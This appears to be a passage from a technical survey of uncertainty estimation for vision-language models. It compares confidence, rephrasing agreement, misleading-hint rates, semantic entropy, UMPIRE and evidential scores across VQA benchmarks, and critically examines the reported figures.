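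Results from related tasks differ on how well uncertainty estimates transfer to new data. For text models that judge whether computer code is correct, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) found that hidden states predicted errors far better than the model's confidence did in-distribution, but this ability did not transfer reliably between benchmarks. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) found a milder effect with Molmo on visual grounding, which means locating the object a phrase describes. Its uncertainty estimate usually worked best when the calibration data came from the same source as the test, but even a badly matched calibration set did no obvious harm. A varied set often came second, so it is a reasonable choice for a developer who has no labelled questions from future users.

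## Agreement across rephrasings, and answers that change under misleading hints

A trained selector needs a model's internal computations and MaxProb needs its probabilities, but companies that sell access to a model over the internet may provide neither. Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, therefore looked for a score that uses only the model's answers, requires no labelled validation questions, and takes few calls to the model, since each call costs money. Their method asks the model several related questions and counts how often the answer stays the same.

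### BLIP's confidence on three kinds of question

To show why an alternative to confidence is needed, Khan and Fu first tested BLIP, a model with about 200 million parameters that its developers had tuned on VQAv2. They used MaxProb as the confidence score and tested the model on the validation sets of three datasets, treating VQAv2 as in-distribution, OK-VQA as out-of-distribution and AdVQA as adversarial. The table shows BLIP's error rate when it answers every question and when it answers only those on which it is most confident.

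| Questions answered | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.3% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Most confident half | 0.6% | 35.3% | 39.9% |
| Most confident tenth | 0.1% | 9.1% | 30.7% |

Khan and Fu write that the error is still about 40% on both harder datasets, AdVQA and OK-VQA, after BLIP rejects half of the questions. Their figures show about 40% on AdVQA but about 35% on OK-VQA. Rejecting half of the questions removes nearly all the errors on VQAv2 but lowers the error rate by only about a third on the other two.

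Low accuracy is part of the reason. BLIP answers fewer than half of the questions in OK-VQA and AdVQA correctly, so even a perfect ranking would leave an error of at least 4.6% on OK-VQA and 14.0% on AdVQA in the top-ranked half of its answers. The rest of the error comes from poor ranking.

OK-VQA and AdVQA differ most in the most confident tenth of answers. On OK-VQA, very confident answers are usually right, but a strict threshold discards many right answers that have low confidence. On AdVQA, about three in ten of the most confident answers are wrong. BLIP would have to decline about 99% of AdVQA questions to reach 20% risk.

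Average confidence shows the same difference. Compared with VQAv2, BLIP's accuracy is 43% lower on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and its mean confidence is 52% lower. On AdVQA's adversarial questions, its accuracy is 49% lower but its mean confidence is only 24% lower, which is too small a drop to match the loss in accuracy.

BLIP's raw confidences are all below about 0.07, so Khan and Fu multiplied them by a constant to compare them with accuracy. They concluded that BLIP is systematically overconfident on AdVQA but not on OK-VQA. They give the constant for AdVQA as 12.5, but their rescaled values correspond to about 20, which is close to the constants for the other two datasets. With 12.5, the confidences would be within about ten points of accuracy at every level. BLIP is therefore overconfident on AdVQA if an operator uses a scale that suits other questions, as an operator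 without labelled AdVQA questions would have to.

### Possible leakage in the VQAv2 results

BLIP's results on VQAv2 may be inflated because the model may have been trained on the questions used to test it. Khan and Fu tested the official released versions of BLIP and a similar model, ALBEF, on VQAv2's validation set. *BLIP* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports tuning it on both the training and the validation questions. *Align before Fuse* (2021), which introduced ALBEF, describes the same practice. A configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Upload configs/vqa.yaml*, also lists both sets as training files.

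This practice is fine when researchers report results on VQAv2's separate test set, as both papers do, but it becomes a problem if someone later uses the validation set as a test. *Contrast and Classify* (2020) avoids this problem by tuning only on the training set when it reports results on validation questions.

However, Khan and Fu state that the released models had trained on 440,000 items from VQAv2, which suggests that the models did not train on the validation set. The training set has 443,000 questions, and adding the validation set would bring the total to about 657,000.

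BLIP's scores fit the leakage explanation better. Its accuracy in Khan and Fu's test is about 84%, while *BLIP* reports about 78% on test questions that the model had not seen. At 1% risk, BLIP covers 55% of the VQAv2 questions using plain confidence. BEiT-3 large, a slightly more accurate model, covered only 39.53% in Wieczorek and colleagues' tests, even with a trained selector. One would expect such high coverage if BLIP had memorised many of the answers. This inference is based on published descriptions and scores, not on an examination of the released model. If it is correct, the contrast between VQAv2 and the harder datasets is exaggerated, although leakage would not explain BLIP's confident errors on AdVQA.

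Khan and Fu's coverage table for ALBEF on VQAv2 is probably a mistaken copy of the one for BLIP. The two tables are identical in all 90 entries, although the models differ in accuracy and get different results on the other datasets. The numbers agree with BLIP's error rates above.

### From human rephrasings to generated ones

A person who understands a question should give the same answer when it is reworded. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether VQA models do. They selected 40,504 questions from VQAv2's validation set, one per photograph, and had people write three rephrasings of each that kept the same answer. Other people checked the 121,512 rephrasings and rejected 1,320, which the team had rewritten. One of the models, MUTAN, scored 59.08% on the original questions but 46.87% on the rephrasings.

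Shah and colleagues also proposed a consensus score. If a question has $n$ wordings and the model answers $m$ of them correctly, the score for groups of size $k$ is the share of such groups in which every answer is right:

$$CS(k) = \binom{m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

A model that answers three of a question's four wordings correctly has a $CS(2)$ of 3/6, a $CS(3)$ of 1/4 and a $CS(4)$ of zero. MUTAN's average score fell from 56.68% on single questions to 32.76% when it had to answer all four wordings correctly.

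Computing the consensus score requires the correct answers, so a deployed system cannot use it to decide when to abstain. Khan and Fu's method compares the model's answers only with each other. A model that gives the same wrong answer to all four wordings therefore has perfect agreement, even though its consensus score is zero.

The method borrows a cycle that Shah and colleagues used for training. Their VQA model answered a question, a second network wrote a new question to fit that answer, and the VQA model learned to answer the new question correctly too. Khan and Fu leave the VQA model unchanged and run the cycle when a user asks a question:

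1. The VQA model $f$ gives an answer $a_0$ to the question about the image $v$.
2. A question generator receives the image and $a_0$, and writes a question $q'_i$ that should have $a_0$ as its answer.
3. The VQA model answers $q'_i$.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to five generated questions and computes the share of answers that match $a_0$.

With $k$ generated questions, the agreement is

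$$c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big[f(v,q'_i)=a_0\big].$$

Khan and Fu trained the generator, another version of BLIP, on VQAv2's training set to generate a question from an image and an answer. Its output is partly random, so it can produce several different questions for the same answer.

Suppose a user asks "How many roses does the vase have?" and the model answers "5". In Khan and Fu's example, the generator then rephrases the question as "how many roses are there?", "how many flowers are in the vase?", "how many roses?" and, twice, "how many roses are in the vase?" If the model answers 5, 6, 5, 5 and 5, the agreement is 4/5. One of those matches adds no information, because a model that always picks its most probable answer gives the same answer to a repeated question.

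The generator never receives the user's question, so its output may not be a rephrasing. For the answer "big sandwich", one of its questions was "why are the people hungry?". A model is unlikely to answer that with "big sandwich", so agreement falls even if the model's first answer was right. The problem is worse for yes/no questions, because a generator given a photograph and the word "yes" can ask about anything true of the scene. Agreement then has little to do with the original question.

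Shah and colleagues had tried to limit this problem. They also gave their generator information about the parts of the image that the VQA model had used, and they kept a generated question only if the model answered it correctly or it was similar enough to the original. Khan and Fu do not filter the questions, which they call "pseudo-rephrasings". They argue that the questions need not mean the same thing as long as they have the same answer. Agreement is high when the model's internal representations of the questions all fall in a region to which it assigns one answer, and low when they are spread over several regions.

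### Coverage at each level of agreement

Khan and Fu grouped the questions by how many of the five generated rephrasings led to the original answer. Within each group, they ranked the answers by confidence and measured coverage at a fixed risk. The first row of the table includes every question, so it shows the coverage from ranking by confidence alone.

| Agreements required | OK-VQA at 20% risk, BLIP | OK-VQA at 20% risk, ALBEF | AdVQA at 30% risk, BLIP | AdVQA at 30% risk, ALBEF |
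|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% | 9% | 7% |
| At least 1 | 30% | 29% | 11% | 9% |
| At least 2 | 33% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| At least 3 | 37% | 37% | 10% | 11% |
| At least 4 | 38% | 42% | 8% | 11% |
| 5 | 44% | 47% | 4% | 12% |

On OK-VQA, coverage rises steadily as the required agreement increases. On AdVQA, it rises slightly for ALBEF, but for BLIP it falls by more than half. BLIP's fall is based on very few questions. AdVQA questions are spread almost evenly across agreement levels, so roughly a sixth have five agreements, and 4% of those is only a few dozen.

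Each coverage figure is also a share of only the questions that pass the agreement filter, and fewer pass as the filter gets stricter. About 40% of OK-VQA questions have five agreements. BLIP can answer 44% of these at 20% risk, or about 18% of the whole dataset, compared with 25% using confidence alone. Requiring just one agreement would keep nearly 90% of the questions and give an overall coverage of about 26%, practically the same as with no filter. On AdVQA, requiring five agreements would cut BLIP's overall coverage at 30% risk from 9% to under 1%.

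When confidence is available, it is a better score than agreement for choosing which questions to answer on both OK-VQA and AdVQA. If BLIP answers only the OK-VQA questions with five agreements, its error is between 40% and 45%. If it answers the 40% of questions on which it is most confident, a group of about the same size, its error is 30%. On AdVQA, its error is between 50% and 55% for questions with five agreements and about 35% for the fifth of questions on which it is most confident.

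Agreement is therefore most useful when a service returns only its answers. BLIP's error on OK-VQA is still about ten points lower on questions where its answer agrees across five rephrasings, though checking this takes five extra calls to the model. Agreement may also add information that confidence lacks, because Khan and Fu found that the two rank answers differently. Some high-confidence answers had low agreement and were wrong, and some low-confidence answers had high agreement and were right. A combined score could use both kinds of information without discarding every question with low agreement.

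The question generator can be much smaller than the model under test. Khan and Fu used one with 200 million parameters for BLIP-2, whose language model has 11 billion, and higher agreement again went with lower risk. This matters to a user who can run only a small model alongside a commercial service. However, BLIP and ALBEF chose their answers from a list of frequent answers for each dataset, which an operator would not have for unfamiliar questions. With free text, the system would have to decide whether "bike" and "a red bicycle" are the same answer before counting agreements.

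### Why agreement helps less on adversarial questions

Disagreement between answers to rephrased questions reveals errors that depend on the wording. If a model misreads an unusual phrase, a plainer question may get a different answer, and the system can then abstain. But a model that counts three people in a photograph of four will probably count three whatever the wording. This is a systematic error, a wrong answer that the model gives with high probability every time. AdVQA has many counting questions, so such errors are probably common there.

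The generator can also replace a hard question with an easier one. Suppose a photograph shows a man with a phone and, half hidden behind a car, a woman with an umbrella. A user asks what the woman is holding, and the model wrongly answers "phone". The generator receives the photograph and the word "phone", and may write "what is the man holding?". The model correctly answers "phone", which counts as agreement with its earlier wrong answer. The risk is probably greater on AdVQA because the generator learned to write typical VQAv2 questions, which seldom ask about such details.

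Generated questions can also assume that the wrong answer is true. When Khan and Fu gave the generator a photograph of a surfer and the answer "unicorns", it produced "what animals are in the water?", which misleadingly implies that there are animals in the picture. An implausible answer like "unicorns" may still lead to disagreement, because nothing prompts the model to name that animal. If the wrong answer is plausible, the question may lead the model to repeat it. Khan and Fu attribute this behaviour to the training data, which contain few questions about things absent from the picture.

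### Misleading hints

Generated questions may lead a model back to its first answer. In *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, Dang, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead push the model away from it. They record the model's answer to a multiple-choice or true/false question about an image, then ask the question again with a misleading hint. The misleading rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong.

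The researchers use two kinds of misleading hint. An explicit hint names a wrong option, for example by stating that it is the true answer or by attributing it to the user or to GPT-4. An implicit hint gives misleading context without naming an option, such as a remark that blue buses are rare in cities when the question is about a blue bus. GPT-4o wrote the implicit hints from the image, the question and the options, because people needed about four minutes to write each one.

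Twelve open models changed 65.39% of their right answers across nine standard datasets when given explicit misleading hints. The position and length of the hint made almost no difference. Misleading text also lowered the accuracy of VideoLLaMA-2 on questions about video, both with and without sound.

Dang and colleagues then built a benchmark of 2,500 questions on which explicit hints had misled at least six of the twelve models. The table groups these questions by how many models the hints had misled during selection and gives the misleading rate for each group. The first row averages the rates across all twelve open models and five closed ones, including GPT-4o.

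| Models and type of hint | 6 misled | 9 misled | All 12 misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 models, explicit | 45.9% | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| All 17 models, implicit | 73.6% | 80.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o, explicit | 27.4% | 56.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o, implicit | 46.5% | 70.4% | 78.8% |
| 12 open models after fine-tuning, explicit | 4.8% | 8.7% | 7.4% |
| 12 open models after fine-tuning, implicit | 22.6% | 37.8% | 37.9% |

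As with AdVQA, these results are partly due to how the questions were selected. The 65% on the original datasets is a fairer estimate for the open models. GPT-4o was not used to select the questions, so its 77.6% shows that the weakness extended beyond the open models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how often misleading hints change current models' answers.

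Adding a warning to the prompt that it might contain misleading information helped little, and the misleading rate stayed at about 70%. Fine-tuning each open model on 1,000 questions with explicit hints and 1,000 with implicit ones, none of which were in the benchmark, worked much better. Average misleading rates fell to about 7% for explicit hints and 33% for implicit hints. Training on explicit hints alone gave little protection against implicit ones.

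Dang and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users seldom try to mislead a model on purpose. But a user can do so by accident, for instance by including a mistaken guess with the question.

### Uncertainty or compliance

Dang and colleagues treat a changed answer as a sign that the model was uncertain, and propose the misleading rate as an alternative that takes less compute than sampling many answers. They have some evidence for this interpretation. Questions with a higher misleading rate had less consistent answers when a model answered them twenty times, and models with a higher rate tended to be less accurate. Implicit hints also support the interpretation, because a model cannot follow one simply by copying an option from the prompt.

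But a model can also change its answer because it has learned to accept what the prompt states, even when the image clearly contradicts it. In the reverse test, where the model was wrong at first and the hint named the right answer, the open models switched to the right answer 83.35% of the time. They followed most hints, whether true or false. If compliance were the only cause, the rates for true and false hints should be about equal, so uncertainty may explain some of the 18-point gap. But part of the gap may also arise because the image supports a true hint and contradicts a false one.

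The two rates also indicate how well such a test could detect errors. On a true/false question, a system can always suggest the opposite answer without knowing which is right. If the model abandoned 65.39% of its right answers and 83.35% of its wrong ones, and the system used each change as a warning, the AUROC would be

$$0.5 + \frac{0.8335-0.6539}{2} \approx 0.59.$$

This is only slightly better than chance. The calculation assumes that the averages over all question types also hold for true/false questions. With more than two options, the test would probably do worse, because the system would have to guess which alternative to suggest.

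The effects of fine-tuning also cast doubt on whether most answer changes reflect uncertainty about the image. Fine-tuning cut the misleading rate for explicit hints to about a tenth, but raised accuracy by only about five points on the benchmark and one point on two other datasets. The models apparently learned much more about disregarding hints than about reading images. The average ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.23, but better calibration does not imply better discrimination.

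Fine-tuning models to resist false hints also makes them less responsive to true ones. On SEED-Bench, another dataset of multiple-choice questions, the fine-tuned models changed only 7.02% of their right answers after a false hint, but they also corrected only 15.63% of their wrong answers after a true one.

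## The spread of sampled answers, and errors that every sample repeats

Sampling methods run the model several times on the same image and question, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and treat variation among the answers as a sign of uncertainty. Keeping the question fixed avoids the problems that a rephrasing can change what is being asked and a misleading hint can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the image. The temperature setting controls the randomness. Near zero, the model almost always picks its most probable token, while at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

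Methods that measure the spread of sampled answers assume that a model will guess when it doesn't know the answer, and that its guesses will vary. Researchers call these varying wrong guesses confabulations. The assumption fails for systematic errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Semantic entropy

Counting distinct strings would exaggerate the doubt, since "bike" and "bicycle" would count as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed for text-only models in 2023, counts meanings instead:

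1. Sample several answers, often ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same, usually with a separate language model that judges whether one answer implies another.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the score is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Suppose the ten answers are "bike" four times, "bicycle" twice, "a bike" once and "scooter" three times. Counted as four different strings, they have an entropy of 1.28. Grouped by meaning, they fall into two groups with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy is 0.61. The entropy over meanings is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

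Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that the score ignores how far apart the answers' meanings are. A seven-to-three split between "pouch" and "bag" gets the same value as one between "pouch" and "elephant".

### EigenScore and UMPIRE

EigenScore accounts for how far apart the sampled answers are and does not need to group them. It represents each answer by an embedding from inside the model, then computes the logarithm of the determinant of the embeddings' covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The determinant is large when the embeddings spread out in many directions. If the embeddings follow a normal distribution, their entropy is $\frac{1}{2}\ln\det\Sigma$ plus a constant, so EigenScore also measures entropy, but over continuous embeddings instead of groups.

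EigenScore gives every sampled answer the same weight, however probable the model considers it. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, combine the spread of the embeddings with the model's own probabilities. For $k$ sampled answers, their score is

$$V = \frac{1}{2k}\ln\det\big(\Phi\Phi^\top + \epsilon I\big) + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

The matrix $\Phi$ has one row per answer, which is the embedding at the answer's final token, scaled to length 1. The product $\Phi\Phi^\top$ is therefore a table of the cosine similarities between the answers, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Its determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span. For two answers with cosine similarity $s$, and ignoring $\epsilon$, the volume term is

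$$\tfrac{1}{4}\ln(1-s^2).$$

A similarity of 0.99 gives about −0.98, and a similarity of 0.2 gives about −0.01, so answers that differ more in meaning get a higher value. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite when answers are identical.

The probability term uses $p_i$, the probability that the model gives to the whole of answer $i$. Averaged over many samples, $1-p_i$ equals

$$1-\sum_y p(y)^2,$$

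which is the probability that two independently sampled answers differ. Lau and colleagues call it quadratic entropy. It is 0.18 if the model gives one answer 90% and another 10%, and 0.5 if it gives each of them half.

In the example, let $\alpha$ be 1. If the two similar answers each have a probability of 0.45, the complete score is −0.98 + 0.55 = −0.43. If the two dissimilar answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the score is −0.01 + 0.75 = 0.74. In practice, Lau and colleagues use unlabelled questions from the same dataset to set $\alpha$ so that the two terms have similar typical sizes.

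The two terms complement each other. When several wordings of one answer share the probability, the probability term rises although the model has no doubt about the fact, but the volume term stays low. A small probability term, in turn, limits how much the meanings can vary. Let $w_j$ be the total probability of all answers with meaning $j$. Grouping wordings can only raise the sum of squares, and that sum cannot exceed the largest $w_j$, so

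$$w_{\max} \ge \sum_j w_j^2 \ge \sum_y p(y)^2.$$

If the quadratic entropy is 0.1, one meaning has at least 90% of the probability, but that meaning may still be wrong.

### Results on ordinary, hard and adversarial questions

Lau and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-13B for questions about images, Phi-4-multimodal for speech and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B for video. The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for each score. Token entropy here means the average uncertainty per token over the sampled answers.

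| Test set | Rephrasing agreement | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | EigenScore | UMPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 83.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 |
| OK-VQA | 52.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 73.6 | 75.0 |
| AdVQA | 64.8 | 64.0 | 75.9 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 74.6 | 65.8 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 68.6 | 62.0 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| SLUE (speech) | – | 88.2 | 89.1 | about 89 | 89.5 |
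| Spoken-SQuAD (speech) | – | 76.6 | 81.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| Video-MME (video) | – | 69.4 | 73.1 | 80.0 | 81.2 |

UMPIRE has the highest AUROC in every row, but on average it leads EigenScore by only about one point and semantic entropy by about three.

Every score does worse on OK-VQA and AdVQA than on VQAv2. UMPIRE loses 12 points on OK-VQA and 9 on AdVQA, while rephrasing agreement loses 22 and 10. LLaVA-1.5's tuning data includes OK-VQA, so the loss there is not due to an unfamiliar source. The need for outside knowledge is a more likely cause. It is unclear which dataset the AdVQA row refers to, because the paper's references list Adversarial VQA, a separate dataset from 2021, rather than Sheng and colleagues' AdVQA. Both datasets are older than LLaVA-1.5, so neither targets this model's mistakes.

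UMPIRE reaches an AUROC of 82.0 on MathVista and 80.0 on VQA-RAD, even though their images look much less like everyday photographs than those in OK-VQA. Unfamiliar or difficult material therefore does not always lower AUROC, possibly because a model that cannot solve a problem at all produces varied guesses, which sampling methods are designed to detect.

A good AUROC does not make a system useful if most of its answers are wrong. UMPIRE has the same AUROC, 81.2, on Spoken-SQuAD and Video-MME. Lau and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system withheld more of its most uncertain ones, then averaged these accuracies. The average was 71.9% on Spoken-SQuAD but 20.7% on Video-MME.

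The near-chance result for rephrasing agreement on OK-VQA may depend on the model or on how the team implemented the method. Huy and colleagues tested rephrasing agreement on the same dataset with Gemma3-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-8B, and measured AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.72.

After rescaling to a range from 0 to 1, UMPIRE's scores also matched error rates more closely, with an average ECE of 0.075, compared with 0.214 for semantic entropy and 0.232 for EigenScore. The correlation between score and error rate averaged 0.89, against 0.79 for EigenScore. But the rescaling, like $\alpha$, used unlabelled questions from the dataset under test. An operator who receives a mixture of familiar and shifted questions would need one $\alpha$ and one scale for all of them. These results do not show how well a threshold chosen on VQAv2 would work on AdVQA.

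Sampling takes more time, but a few answers are enough. On VQAv2, UMPIRE's AUROC is 0.849 with two samples, 0.867 with five and 0.876 with fifty, while the time per question grows from 0.56 to 1.04 to 8.38 seconds. The best single-answer score, the probability of the whole answer, took 0.23 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.633.

### A second model as a proxy

UMPIRE needs probabilities and embeddings, which GPT-4o does not provide. Lau and colleagues therefore sampled answers from GPT-4o and obtained both by passing those answers, with the image and the question, to LLaVA-1.5-13B. On VQAv2, OK-VQA and AdVQA, this version of UMPIRE distinguished GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones better than the other methods, including the confidence that GPT-4o stated when asked.

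To measure the effect of using a proxy, Lau and colleagues treated LLaVA-1.5-13B as the closed model and used several other models as proxies for it. AUROC was 0.840 to 0.875 with a proxy and 0.876 without one. The volume term changed little because different models place the same answers at similar distances. The probability term degraded more because, with a proxy, it also reflects disagreement between the two models. The researchers recommend the proxy for ranking answers but advise against reading its values as error rates.

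A weaker proxy could cause false alarms by giving a low probability to correct answers on questions that only the stronger model can answer. But if GPT-4o repeats a wrong answer in every sample, a low probability from LLaVA might reveal the error. An experiment would have to separate these two effects.

### Why repeated errors escape

Lau and colleagues concede that UMPIRE cannot detect a wrong answer that the model repeats with high probability. When ten sampled answers are identical, the volume term is at its lowest possible value. If each answer has a probability of 0.97, the quadratic entropy is only 0.03. Semantic entropy is zero and EigenScore is also at its minimum, so all three scores place the error among the model's least uncertain answers.

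More samples do not solve the problem. If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.97, ten samples will all repeat it about 74% of the time. In a hundred samples, about three would differ, but that would only confirm that the model is nearly certain.

A respectable AUROC can hide many such errors. Suppose that a score ranks confabulations as more uncertain than right answers 95% of the time. It cannot distinguish systematic errors from right answers at all, so it ranks those correctly half of the time. If a third of the errors are systematic, the AUROC is

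$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.95 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5 = 0.80,$$

which is close to UMPIRE's results on several datasets. If the model's accuracy is 80%, it makes systematic errors on 6.7% of the questions. These errors pass any threshold as often as right answers do, so risk can never fall below 6.7/86.7, or about 7.7%. C@1% is zero at an AUROC of 0.80.

The share of systematic errors in the example is an assumption, and it cannot be determined from AUROC alone. A more direct test is to ask questions that a model is likely to be both wrong and certain about.

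### Images that contradict common knowledge

A model that has learned that dogs have four legs may answer "4" every time it is asked about a picture of a dog with five, because what it has learned makes the wrong answer very probable. Huy and colleagues used two datasets of this kind. VILP has 900 items, consisting of 300 ordinary images and two adversarial variants of each. In the variants, the wording suggests an answer that the image contradicts. "Vision Language Models are Biased" has 458 misleading images that encourage a model to rely on memorised associations.

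Huy and colleagues first tested whether a model's answers have low semantic entropy when the model is confident about the image itself. A multimodal model turns an image into a series of visual tokens. They used the model's output layer to convert each token's final representation into probabilities over the vocabulary, then averaged the entropy of these distributions. They called an image "visually confident" if this average was among the lowest 20% and "visually uncertain" if among the highest 20%.

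They then looked only at adversarial VILP questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly. Semantic entropy was high for the visually uncertain images, as it should be for wrong answers. It was low for the visually confident ones, so repeated sampling gave almost no sign that those answers were wrong.

Their method, Visual Semantic Entropy, changes the image slightly before each sample:

1. Take the model's most probable answer as the one to judge.
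2. Make ten copies of the image, each with a little random noise added to the pixels.
3. Sample one answer for each copy, with the question unchanged.
4. Group the answers by meaning, and choose as each group's representative the answer that is closest on average to the others.
5. Add up the distances between the representatives, weighted by the sizes of their groups.

If $w_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$ and $d$ is the distance in meaning between two representatives $r_j$ and $r_l$, the score is

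$$u = \sum_{j \ne l} w_j\,w_l\,d(r_j, r_l).$$

If seven answers are "pouch" and three are "bag", the score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.168 when the distance between the two answers is 0.4, and 0.378 when it is 0.9. If every distance between groups were 1, the score would be the quadratic entropy of the groups. The method is therefore close to UMPIRE's probability term, but it also weights by distance and uses sample counts instead of model probabilities.

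The table gives the AUROC on both datasets for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-4B.

| Score | VILP, Qwen | VILP, Gemma | Biased, Qwen | Biased, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.521 | 0.503 | 0.722 | 0.600 |
| Average token entropy | 0.507 | 0.528 | 0.537 | 0.694 |
| Rephrasing agreement | 0.515 | 0.540 | 0.697 | 0.737 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.535 | 0.660 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Visual Semantic Entropy | 0.650 | 0.665 | 0.826 | 0.776 |

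With Qwen on VILP, every score except Visual Semantic Entropy is close to chance, although semantic entropy reached 0.702 for the same model on A-OKVQA. This is the clearest sign that answers to misleading images can be both wrong and stable. But semantic entropy still reaches 0.728 for Qwen on the other dataset and 0.660 for Gemma on VILP.

Adding noise also helps unevenly. Huy and colleagues describe large improvements on these datasets. That description fits Qwen on VILP, where the gain over semantic entropy is 0.115, but Gemma's gain on VILP is 0.005, which is too small to be meaningful with 900 items. Even in the best result on VILP, a wrong answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a right one about a third of the time. The comparison omits UMPIRE and EigenScore.

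Noise can reveal an error only if the answer depends on the image. A model that misreads an unclear shape may change its answer when the pixels change, but a model that answers from memory without using the image will give the same answer for every noisy copy. Among the visually confident wrong answers, noise raised semantic entropy by an average of 0.16 for Qwen on VILP and by 0.08 to 0.09 in the other three combinations of model and dataset. The increase for Gemma on the "Biased" dataset was not statistically significant. For comparison, one different answer among ten raises semantic entropy from zero to 0.33.

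On A-OKVQA, most of the improvement came from the noise rather than the new formula. For Qwen, adding noise raised the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy from 0.702 to 0.761, and also using distances between groups raised it to 0.783. Noise within the objects mentioned in the question or answer worked better (0.791) than noise elsewhere (0.752), which suggests that the method responds to how clearly the model can read the relevant part of the picture.

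Huy and colleagues left the question unchanged because models react strongly to wording. They combined several rephrasings with several noisy copies of each VILP image and grouped all the answers by meaning. For Qwen, 54% of the answers in a typical group came from a single wording, but only 39% came from a single noisy copy. Three other models showed the same pattern, though the difference was small for Gemma. Answers to different rephrasings can therefore disagree because the model is sensitive to wording, even when the image is clear.

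### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

Scores based on sampling cannot show whether a model is uncertain because it has strong evidence for two incompatible answers or because it has little evidence for any. In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two cases without sampling, by computing one score for conflict and another for ignorance while the model writes a single answer.

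The method uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a set of possibilities as well as to each one alone. In the paper's example, several observers judge whether a light bulb is on. A probability of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. The theory lets an observer assign some belief to "on or off", which measures the observer's ignorance.

| Observer | On | Off | On or off |
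|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Conflict between two observers is the total weight of their incompatible beliefs. It is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and B, and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 for B and C. Conflict is highest between B and C, but A has the most ignorance.

In a multimodal model, the features that enter the final layer take the place of the observers, and the candidates for the next token take the place of "on" and "off". A formula based on the layer's existing weights determines how strongly each feature supports or opposes each candidate, so the method requires no training. Let $e_j^+$ be the total support for candidate $j$ and $e_j^-$ the total opposition. After converting these totals into normalised degrees of support $\eta_j^+$ and opposition $\eta_j^-$, the method computes

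$$\text{conflict} = \sum_j \eta_j^+\,\eta_j^-, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \sum_j e^{-e_j^-}.$$

Conflict is high when the same candidate has both strong support and strong opposition. Ignorance is high when little evidence rules candidates out. It is a sum over candidates, in which a candidate with no opposition adds 1 and one with an opposition of 3 adds 0.05. An answer's score is the average over its tokens.

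The researchers tested four models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The out-of-distribution test has 1,300 yes/no questions about images with unusual styles or poor quality. The adversarial test has 400 yes/no questions about images whose pixels an algorithm changed slightly to cause errors, whereas AdVQA uses unaltered photographs. Another test has multiple-choice questions on which models tend to invent objects or relations, and a fourth consists of attempts to make the models produce harmful content. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the four models.

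| Score | Invented objects and relations | Pixel changes | Out-of-distribution images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.629 | 0.636 | 0.561 |
| Token entropy, one answer | 0.742 | 0.674 | 0.666 |
| Conflict | 0.761 | 0.836 | 0.894 |
| Ignorance | 0.657 | 0.861 | 0.948 |

Both new scores take at most a few thousandths of a second per question, compared with about 0.9 seconds for semantic entropy with ten samples. Because the new scores do not depend on variation between samples, they might also detect some errors that every sample repeats, but the researchers did not test them on VILP or similar images.

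Ignorance reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the out-of-distribution images for two of the models, which is very high for a score that uses no labels. The use of yes/no questions may explain this. If "yes" is the right answer to most questions in a test, nearly every "no" is wrong, so a score that happens to be higher for the token "no" would appear to detect errors without measuring uncertainty. This possibility is worth checking because three of the four models were right less than half the time on the out-of-distribution questions. Guessing would have been more accurate if "yes" and "no" were equally common among the right answers. A test with as many right as wrong answers among both the "yes" and the "no" responses would show whether this explains the high AUROC.

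Huang and colleagues claim that out-of-distribution failures show up mainly as ignorance, and invented objects and relations as conflict. The averages agree with this, but the individual models vary:

| Model | Out-of-distribution: conflict | Out-of-distribution: ignorance | Invented content: conflict | Invented content: ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.809 | 0.999 | 0.774 | 0.716 |
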